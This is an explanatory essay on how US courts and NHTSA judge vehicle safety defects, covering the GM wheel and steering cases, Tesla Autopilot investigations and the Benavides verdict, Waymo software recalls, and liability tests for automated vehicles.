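In the early 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. GM blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with campers. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both positions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, which lawyers call *Wheels*. Judge Leventhal (1975) held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes any misuse the maker could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count.

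A "significant" number of failures is any number that is more than trivial. Whether a number qualifies depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to the vehicle's safety. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, and a statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503. GM had fitted 810,000 of the wheels, so even the projected number was only about one in 540 wheels. The court accepted that this evidence showed a significant number of failures.

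The government doesn't have to find the engineering cause of the failures. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, enough failures create a presumption of a defect, and the maker must then prove that they came from abuse it could not have foreseen. The court sent the case back for trial on that point because some owners had loaded their trucks far beyond the limits. Leventhal also wrote that manufacturers don't have to build vehicles that never fail, and that "commonsense" requires some balancing of safety against cost.

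The ruling on misuse matters most for driver assistance systems. GM's lawyer had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", which made it hard for GM to argue that overloading was unforeseeable. A company that sells automatic steering likewise knows that some drivers will look away from the road. Under *Wheels*, it cannot use that foreseeable inattention as a defence just because the owner's manual warns against it.

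### When a risk is unreasonable

Two decisions in 1977 dealt with defects that GM admitted but considered harmless enough to ignore. The first was about steering arms in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, which could break and leave the driver unable to steer. GM's expert predicted two injuries in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road and put the chance of even one death at under 1%. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) that the risk was unreasonable. Three undisputed facts were enough: GM had sold six times as many replacement steering arms for these cars as for adjacent model years, the arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers lost control when they broke.

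The other decision concerned carburettors that could leak petrol into the engine compartment. At least 665 fires had followed, with between one and 15 injuries, and GM predicted no more than three further injuries. Judge Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, replied that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from such a dangerous part was "unreasonably large". He also noted that NHTSA had decided about seven years earlier not to make GM notify owners, relying on information from GM that failures would fall sharply, a forecast that proved badly wrong.

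These courts gave most weight to what happens when the part fails, so the severity of a fire or lost steering outweighed its rarity. They did not weigh expected injuries against the cost of a remedy. But the remedy was also cheap. Wright stressed that the court was "merely requiring General Motors to notify owners" about a part that had never met GM's own assembly standards. The decisions are weaker support for an expensive remedy against a very rare hazard. A software update to a fleet that the company owns is much closer to the cheap remedy in the carburettor case.

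### Applying the test to software

In September 2016, four months after the fatal Autopilot crash at Williston, NHTSA (2016) issued guidance on how it would apply these decisions to automated technologies. The guidance treats software, including updates after sale, as motor vehicle equipment. NHTSA relies on the record of failures when it does not know why something fails. If it knows the cause, it considers that a defect can exist before anything has failed on the road, for example when an engineer finds code that would drive a car into a crossing lorry.

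To judge the risk, NHTSA considers how likely the hazard is, how often it could occur, how severe it would be and whether its cause is known. If the hazard is serious enough, a low frequency "may not carry as much weight". Under the guidance, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers give up control may also be an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for foreseeable situations in which a distracted driver must take over again.

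The guidance is not binding, and it overstates the case law on one point. It quotes the steering-arm case for the view that a systematic defect across a class of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk, but does not mention there that the quotation comes from Leventhal's partial dissent. The majority agreed with much of his opinion, but Leventhal also wrote that a manufacturer could rebut this presumption with good enough data.

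It is harder to decide what counts as a failure of driving software. A skid, unlike a broken wheel, may happen when nothing is wrong with the car. In the 1980s the government sued GM over brakes on its "X-cars" that allegedly made the rear wheels lock too early. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the *Wheels* test as requiring a significant number of failures "in consequence of the defect", and GM won. NHTSA's guidance cites the 1988 appeal for the point that whether a vehicle has a defect may depend on how its failure rate compares with that of similar vehicles.

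Most crashes of automated vehicles do not by themselves indicate a defect, since cars without automation crash too. A count of crashes therefore proves little until investigators link the crashes to a fault through the cars' logs, a known mechanism or a comparison with similar systems.

### From complaint to recall

Anyone can complain to NHTSA or petition it to investigate. Its staff also look at data that manufacturers must submit, crash reports under the Standing General Order, and the news. Most cases that go further follow roughly the same path:

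| Stage | What happens | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff look for a possible defect in complaints, crash reports and other data | No investigation, or a preliminary evaluation |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA asks the maker for records and looks for similar incidents | Closure, a recall or an engineering analysis |
| Engineering analysis | NHTSA examines the mechanism, tests vehicles and compares them with others | Closure, a recall or a formal request for one |
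| Formal decision | NHTSA hears the maker and can order a recall | Compliance or a trial in a federal court |
| Recall query | NHTSA checks whether the remedy worked | Closure, or pressure for a new or wider recall |

Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. A manufacturer that decides by itself that a defect exists must report it within five working days. If a manufacturer fights a recall order, the court hears the evidence afresh, and the government must show that a defect more likely than not exists.

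NHTSA needs little evidence to open an investigation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) explains that the agency began looking at Waymo's behaviour around school buses after a media report of one incident. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which NHTSA opened five days after the Santa Monica crash, lists a single crash report. One incident cannot show a significant number of failures, but it is enough reason to ask the company about others.

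Hundreds of failures that rarely hurt anyone can matter less to NHTSA than a few that could kill. In February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Teslas that braked for no apparent reason while using driver assistance. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

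### The GM ignition switch

NHTSA's most damaging error at the screening stage involved the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and some other GM cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and kept the airbags from deploying in a crash.

In September 2007 the head of NHTSA's screening division proposed investigating airbags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions. He saw a pattern that similar cars did not have. The evidence included 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM's own field staff. A panel of NHTSA officials met that November, found no discernible trend and decided not to investigate. NHTSA's acting head, David Friedman, told Congress in 2014 that the Cobalt's complaints had not stood out from those of comparable cars. Two special crash investigations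 had also failed to determine why the airbags had not deployed.

The lack of an unusual complaint rate was weak evidence that there was no defect, because the category, airbags that did not deploy, was too broad. Airbags fail to deploy for many reasons, and in some crashes they are not supposed to. Suppose similar models have between 10 and 30 such complaints per 100,000 cars, and a bad switch adds five to a model that would otherwise have 20. Its total of 25 would look ordinary. But if almost no other car switches itself off just before a crash, five complaints of that kind would stand out.

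NHTSA already had clues that the ignition switch was involved. A Wisconsin police officer had linked the switch to the airbags' failure to deploy after a fatal crash in 2006, and one of NHTSA's own crash investigations had found the ignition in the "accessory" position. The panel did not connect these facts. GM had known since at least 2005 that the switch could turn off while the car was being driven, but did not recall the cars until February 2014. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

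GM's concealment was the larger failure, but regulators could repeat the panel's error in reasoning with automated vehicles. The overall rate was unremarkable even though the fault had already killed people, and the panel could not have known which failures to count without understanding the mechanism.

### The first Autopilot investigation and the 40% claim

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in June 2016, after the Williston crash, and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect trend. No maker's automatic brakes at the time could reliably handle a lorry crossing the road, which counted in Tesla's favour. NHTSA also judged that the driver should have had at least seven seconds to see the lorry, and that distractions this long were uncommon. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

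NHTSA wrote in its closing report that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was installed. Tesla had supplied mileages and airbag deployments for 43,781 cars. NHTSA divided the deployments by the miles driven and got 1.3 per million miles before installation and 0.8 after. Tesla cited the 40% figure to defend Autopilot after Walter Huang's death at Mountain View in 2018.

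The calculation could not support that use even if the data were complete. The "after" miles included every mile driven once a car had Autosteer, whether or not the driver had turned it on. In 2018 NHTSA said it had made only a cursory comparison to see whether the cars with Autosteer crashed more, and had not assessed how effective the feature was.

The data were far from complete. Quality Control Systems, a small statistical consultancy, sued to obtain them under freedom of information law and published its reanalysis in 2019. For most of the cars, Tesla had not given the exact mileage when Autosteer was installed. The records had one reading from before installation and another from after, so the miles driven between them could not be assigned to either period. NHTSA left those miles out, and most of them came from cars with little or no recorded driving before Autosteer.

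Missing mileage data can make crash rates appear to fall when they haven't. Suppose that 1,000 cars drive 10 million miles before Autosteer is installed and 10 million after, with ten crashes in each period. The rate is one crash per million miles in both periods. If half of the earlier miles are missing but all ten earlier crashes are counted, the "before" rate becomes two per million miles, and Autosteer appears to halve it.

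Quality Control Systems found 5,714 cars with complete mileage data from before and after Autosteer was installed. Among these cars, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag deployments per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, because the cars were only 13% of the total and were not randomly chosen, and this comparison also ignores whether Autosteer was on. The reanalysis shows that the 40% figure was an artefact of missing data, but the effect of Autosteer remains unknown.

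### The investigation that led to a recall

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a second investigation of Autopilot, after 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles or equipment at emergency scenes. This one became an engineering analysis and grew to cover many other kinds of crash. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 and set aside about half, for example because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been on. It sorted the other 467 by what had happened:

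| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road when its tyres had little grip | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211 crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered very late, or not at all.

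NHTSA had selected the 211 crashes partly because the driver had time to act, so finding drivers who hadn't acted is unsurprising. The count does not show that Autopilot made them inattentive, or that they crashed more often per mile than other drivers. NHTSA's stronger evidence came from comparing designs. It concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that stayed on in situations it could not handle. Other makers' systems gave drivers less freedom or monitored them more closely.

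This follows the reasoning in *Wheels*. Driver inattention was the foreseeable misuse, and the question was whether Tesla had adequately allowed for it. Comparison with other carmakers counted against Tesla on this issue, although it had helped Tesla in 2017, when the issue was automatic braking.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Tesla said in its filing that the controls on Autosteer might not be enough to prevent misuse. The software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Drivers could still use Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, which the NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to prevent.

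NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and simultaneously opened a recall query. It had reports of 20 crashes in cars with the update, and its own early tests had raised doubts. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Without the mileage of the updated cars, NHTSA could not tell from 20 crashes whether the crash rate had fallen. But letting drivers switch off a safeguard against misuse is an obvious weakness, because the drivers who need it are the most likely to switch it off.

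### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the more capable driver assistance system in the Katy crash. It opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By July 2026 the case had reached the engineering analysis stage and covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the website Electrek.

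Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, or about one in 356,000, is not directly comparable to GM's one broken wheel in 540. Every broken wheel counted as a failure, while a camera blinded by glare is included in NHTSA's nine only if the driver also failed to prevent a crash. A better measure of the fault would be the number of times the system could no longer see the road and the driver took over, which Tesla is most likely to have.

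NHTSA's requests to Tesla suggest that it is looking for the cause of the crashes as well as counting them. It sent 24 requests on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August and daily fines for failing to reply. In one, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it would remove forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y and rely on cameras. The document's title doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers knew, but if its contents show they knew cameras alone would fail in glare or fog, NHTSA could rely less on a list of crashes to prove its case.

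Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that sensors with conflicting readings confuse the software and add more risk than they remove, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). This AI-generated article, dated 5 December, also describes the investigation as still under way. It is weak evidence of the case's status, but there is no sign of a closure or a recall. The outcome may depend less on radar than on whether the system detects that its cameras have become unreliable and warns the driver early enough.

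### Recalls when nobody had died

NHTSA can find a safety defect without a death or even a crash. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their Full Self-Driving software could let them roll slowly through stop signs, although the company knew of no crashes this had caused. Tesla had deliberately programmed the behaviour, so nobody had to infer its cause from a pattern of incidents.

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past while the lights were still on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes classified a stationary Waymo as blocking the school bus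 and needing to move.

Waymo saw the first such event on 22 September and identified the cause in October. It decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. There had been 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A week later Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), she asked whether there was a fix and, if so, whether Waymo planned to file a recall to cover it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file one.

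The cars already had the new software by then, but the recall put the defect, the remedy and the dates on public record, and NHTSA could hold the company to them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but Austin's schools said that five incidents in November had come after an update. By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB is separately investigating that incident and others like it.

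In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), reports that NHTSA has kept the total confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

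Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the cars could still have passed school buses less often per mile than before. The faulty August release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while NHTSA could count later incidents for much longer and in a growing fleet. However, if that release had been the only cause, removing the fault should have nearly ended the incidents. Either the fix was incomplete or something else was also causing the cars to pass school buses, and the query is meant to find out which.

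Waymo's next freeway problem, cars driving into construction zones, went through two rounds of repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

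The first repair seems to have addressed the problem with planned closures seen in the Phoenix events. The Bay Area events exposed a broader weakness in recognising and respecting construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June while it finished updating 3,871 vehicles. With the revised software, vehicles also slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

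Because the cars share software, one road closure can cause the same error in every car that reaches it. Treating the five events of 19 April and the seven of 18 May as independent failures would therefore overestimate the number of separate situations that went wrong and underestimate how many cars a single unusual day could affect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a third recall, of Waymo vehicles that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

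### Why Waymo's crash rate did not prevent the recalls

Waymo had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers throughout this period, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company cited its safety record when it announced the school bus recall. That record did not resolve the concern about school buses. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault, so the fault had not raised its crash rate. A fleet could pass school buses illegally for months, and its crash rate would not rise until a vehicle hit a child.

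A manufacturer also cannot legally offset a defect by showing that the rest of the vehicle is safe. The statutory test is whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk, and in the GM cases the courts did not ask whether Cadillacs were otherwise safe. Under NHTSA's guidance, manufacturers need not build vehicles that never fail, but the guidance includes no credit for crashes prevented elsewhere.

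Waymo would have a better argument if it compared rates for the same situation. If its cars passed stopped school buses less often than people do, it could argue that the risk was not unreasonable, since *Wheels* makes the failure rates of comparable parts relevant. But the comparison in the case law is with other manufacturers' parts, and the GM decisions do not settle whether human drivers can serve instead. Waymo's Safety Board had also considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and still chose a recall. The "commonsense" weighing of cost would have been difficult for Waymo too, because it installed the fix everywhere only 18 days after deciding on it.

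A fleet's crash rate is more relevant to how the cars should operate while engineers work on a repair than to whether the failure is a defect. During its construction zone problem, Waymo kept its cars off some or all freeways but continued to run them on other streets, where their record was good. Austin's schools asked for a similar limit that would keep Waymos off the road during pick-up and drop-off times, and were still asking for it in January.

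## How courts use statistics and engineering evidence

A recall repairs a class of vehicles but doesn't compensate people those vehicles have already hurt. They have to sue, usually under state law, and persuade a court that a particular person or company is liable for their crash. State courts apply their own tests for a defect, not NHTSA's, so a jury can find a car defective even without a recall.

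### Routes to liability

Injured people have four main routes and often use several in the same suit:

| Route | What the injured person must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or company did not take reasonable care | A company leaves one tired operator to supervise a test car |
| Manufacturing defect | This car departed from its own design | A factory worker fits one car's camera at the wrong angle |
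| Design defect | The design itself was not safe enough | The software in every car ignores crossing lorries |
| Failure to warn | The maker gave inadequate warnings about a foreseeable risk | The manual does not mention that cruise control ignores stopped cars at high speed |

Plaintiffs must also show that the failing caused the harm, whichever claim they bring. The last three are product liability claims, which in their pure form do not require proof that the maker was careless. Most states have since brought some test of reasonableness back into design cases.

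Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), expect design defects to matter most for automated vehicles. They cite counts showing that US courts resolved 5,000 to 12,000 negligence claims over car crashes each year from 2000, but fewer than 200 product claims against vehicle makers. When software replaces the driver, more claims will have to be product claims, which usually require costly engineering experts.

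Law professor William Widen and safety engineer Philip Koopman have proposed a way to avoid that cost. Courts would hold the software to the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. Someone hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light would then only have to prove that it ran the light, as if a person had been driving.

### Two tests for a defective design

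Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test is now more common. It normally requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and to show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

Suppose a driverless taxi from the invented fleet described earlier drives into a lorry crossing its path in daylight and kills its passenger. The fleet has 0.60 deaths per 100 million miles, half the human rate, but crashes with crossing lorries account for 0.30 of those 0.60 deaths.

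Under the consumer-expectation test, the jury asks whether an ordinary passenger would expect the taxi to brake for a lorry in plain view, and almost anyone would. The fleet's good safety record does little to help the maker. It could count against the company if the company had advertised it, because passengers who hear that a car is twice as safe as a human driver will expect more of it.

Under the risk-utility test, the passenger's family needs to show an alternative design. Their expert proposes software that brakes sooner for crossing objects and would cut deaths from crossing lorries to 0.01 per 100 million miles. The maker replies that this software would also brake for bridges and road signs, and that cars behind would run into the taxis. If it caused 2,000 needless hard stops per 100 million miles, and one in 100,000 of them killed someone, that would add 0.02 deaths. The fleet's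 death rate would still fall from 0.60 to 0.33 per 100 million miles. If the change cost $20 million and the fleet drove 10 billion miles with it, it would prevent 27 deaths at about $740,000 each, and the family would have a strong case.

The maker's objection would succeed if more than about one needless stop in 6,900 were fatal, because the change would then no longer save lives overall. Fleet statistics are therefore useful under this test if they compare the two designs across all situations. Comparing the software with human drivers adds little, because both versions are safer than people.

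### "Safer overall" as a defence

Manufacturers have argued more broadly that a product with a good overall safety record cannot be defective. Marchant and Bazzi describe how General Motors defended pickup trucks with fuel tanks on their sides by arguing that the trucks were safer in rear impacts, and safer overall, than trucks with tanks at the back. But judges and juries considered only the kind of crash at issue in each case. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, but an appeals court later overturned the verdict.

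GM compared only two places for the tank, which weakened its argument. A tank between the rails of the truck's frame is better protected from the side, and GM moved it there in later models. When a manufacturer says that a design change would create other risks, the court should ask whether every feasible change would do so or only the one the manufacturer chose for comparison.

Vaccine makers could not avoid liability to an injured person by pointing to the people the vaccine had protected, either. Marchant and Bazzi find this reasonable because the maker can spread the cost of compensation over all its customers. But they warn that large awards can drive a beneficial product off the market, as was happening with vaccines before Congress created a separate compensation scheme in 1986.

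Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, proposed in 2017 that courts accept a fully automated vehicle's design as reasonably safe if testing before sale showed it was at least twice as safe as conventional cars. This would make liability more predictable. But the invented fleet would meet this standard despite its lorry fault, and its maker would have less reason to repair the fault. Showing before sale that a vehicle halves the death rate would also take hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

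Injured people may not need to find the faulty code to prove a defect. Marchant and Bazzi note that courts can infer a defect when a product fails in a way that ordinarily results from one, and they expect judges and juries to do so when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule and crashes. They also doubt that makers will avoid liability by arguing that a crash was unforeseeable. In their example, a car mistakes a green balloon for a green light. The maker may not have foreseen the balloon, but it knew that its software could behave dangerously in new situations.

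### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the crash and the experts

The most important trial so far concerned driver assistance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

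The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a message on the screen 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away.

Tesla blamed McGee. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking, and he accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he had known it was his job to stop at signs. Tesla argued that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the cruise control, and 66 seconds before the crash the car had displayed a message that it would not brake. The two sides disagreed about which functions pressing the pedal had switched off, so Judge Beth Bloom left that question to the jury.

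The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, relied on two engineering experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, who identified these faults in the design:

- **Weak monitoring.** Autopilot locked out a driver who ignored repeated warnings, but only until the driver parked and restarted the trip. McGee had 23 lockouts in three months and took 2.5 minutes on average to get Autopilot back. He had already had one on the day of the crash.
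- **No limit on roads.** Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car could tell what kind of road it was on, but let him use the feature anyway.
- **No response to obstacles.** The car detected the danger and did nothing about it.

Causation was difficult to show because both experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom held that an expert needs a reliable basis rather than certainty. But she excluded Moore's opinions that Tesla had trained owners badly and had created a risk by releasing "beta" software, because he had not explained how he reached them.

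The monitoring theory had the best evidence. Moore argued that a lockout should last a week, a policy Tesla later adopted. Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of every later lockout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on the day of the crash. But a driver who triggered a lockout on almost every commute would either have lost Autopilot for most of those three months or started paying attention to keep it. Nobody knows whether McGee would have looked down if he had been steering the car himself.

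Stempel (2025) reports for Reuters that Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, even though McGee had driven carelessly. Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the claims of design defect and failure to warn to go to trial. She kept the failure-to-warn claim partly because owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. The victim, Benavides Leon, had never agreed to supervise Autopilot or seen a warning about it, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case with a third-party victim.

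Florida uses the consumer-expectation test, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove an alternative design. This weakened Tesla's point that the plaintiffs could not name another car that would have braked. The test also made Tesla's advertising relevant. In the same court's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, Bloom admitted promotional videos and statements by Elon Musk as evidence of what an ordinary buyer would expect, whether or not McGee had seen them.

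Fleet statistics came into the case similarly, through Bloom's earlier order, which lists Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report among the company's public claims. The report purported to show that cars on Autopilot were far safer. A crash rate a company publishes to reassure buyers can thus become evidence that buyers expected more than they got. Bloom's three orders on trial evidence do not rule on whether Autopilot's overall crash rate could be a defence.

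### Which other crashes the jury could hear about

Lawyers for injured people often want to tell the jury about other crashes. Federal courts in Florida allow this if the crashes are substantially similar, recent enough, and more informative than prejudicial. The crashes must closely match the one in the case if the lawyers want to prove that a design is dangerous, but a looser match is enough to prove "notice", meaning that the company knew or should have known of a problem.

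In the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), Bloom admitted the Williston and Delray Beach crashes and one in Kanagawa, Japan. Tesla objected that none of those drivers was pressing the accelerator or reaching for something, and that all had their hands off the wheel. Bloom replied that all were distracted despite Tesla's monitoring, which was the weakness the plaintiffs alleged. The differences affected how much weight the jury should give the crashes.

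She at first excluded 229 other crashes, including the 211 frontal collisions from NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation, because the plaintiffs had not given even the dates or the car models. A week later, in the *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), she let the plaintiffs use those of the 211 that happened before the Key Largo crash, but only to show notice. This use is sensible because a list of crashes without mileages can still show that a company had reason to look into a problem.

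Her main rulings on what the jury could hear were:

| Evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Williston, Delray Beach and Kanagawa crashes | Allowed |
| NHTSA's frontal crashes before April 2019 | Allowed only to show notice |
| Tesla's 2023 recall | Allowed only to show that the change was feasible |
| Factual reports by NTSB investigators | Allowed |
| NTSB board reports and recommendations | Excluded |

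The limit on the recall evidence comes from a general rule against using later repairs to prove earlier fault. Without the rule, companies might delay repairs for fear of helping the people suing them.

### Why the jury could not read the NTSB's conclusions

Under federal law, "no part" of an NTSB board report may be used in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The plaintiffs argued that this rule covered only suits over the crash in the report, so they could use the Williston report in a case about the Key Largo crash. Bloom disagreed because a "matter" could also be an alleged design defect. She also refused to separate the facts in a board report from its conclusions.

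The bar on using NTSB reports in lawsuits protects the board's work. If companies and injured people could use the board's findings to win lawsuits, they would have a strong motive to influence those findings, and investigators would have to write with a trial in mind. The bar also leaves the jury to decide the cause for itself. Parties can still use individual investigators' factual reports, which record details such as speeds, measurements and log data, because these are not reports of the board. The bar does not cover NHTSA reports.

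The NTSB's 2017 recommendations to Tesla addressed two of the faults the plaintiffs alleged in the Key Largo case, weak driver monitoring and the lack of limits on which roads drivers could use the system on. The plaintiffs could not use the board's reports to tell the jury about these recommendations, and Bloom also barred Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's former chairman, from testifying that Tesla had never replied to them. The plaintiffs had to use other evidence, such as the earlier crashes, to show that Tesla knew of the danger.

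### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* describes the verdict as the first to find Autopilot defective. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury set compensation at about $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Reports of a $329 million verdict include McGee's share, which Tesla does not owe. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

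The 33% is a share of responsibility, not the probability that Autopilot contributed to the death. Before dividing the fault, the jury had to find that Autopilot more likely than not contributed.

Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in July, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is fair when applied to the theory that the car should have braked. It is weaker when applied to limits on where drivers can use the system, because Moore had evidence that at least two other carmakers already had such limits in 2019.

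Punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, which a driver's greater share of the fault does not determine. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) nevertheless contends that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

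### A case Tesla won

In October 2023 a California jury found for Tesla in a suit over the death of Micah Lee. His Model 3 had left a motorway near Los Angeles in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire, and his two passengers were badly hurt. The passengers and Lee's estate said that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road. Tesla said that Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that nobody had shown Autopilot was on. The jurors voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

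The main difference was what the plaintiffs had to prove about the car. Lee's passengers had to convince the jury that the system had malfunctioned in the last seconds, and the two sides disputed whether it was even on. In *Benavides*, both sides agreed that Autopilot was on to some degree, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove a malfunction. They could argue that it had worked as Tesla designed it, on a road it was not meant for and with a driver it had repeatedly detected not paying attention. The Lee verdict is therefore not evidence that Autopilot's design was sound, because the jury answered a narrower question about one car.

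Claims can also fail on causation even if a better design was available. One father argued that the batteries in the Tesla in which his son died should have contained a fire retardant. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of his suit because there was no evidence that the retardant would have saved his son (Konnath, 2025, *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal*).

### The prosecution of the Uber operator

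After the Tempe crash, the local prosecutors passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a company, and returned the operator's case to the original office. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

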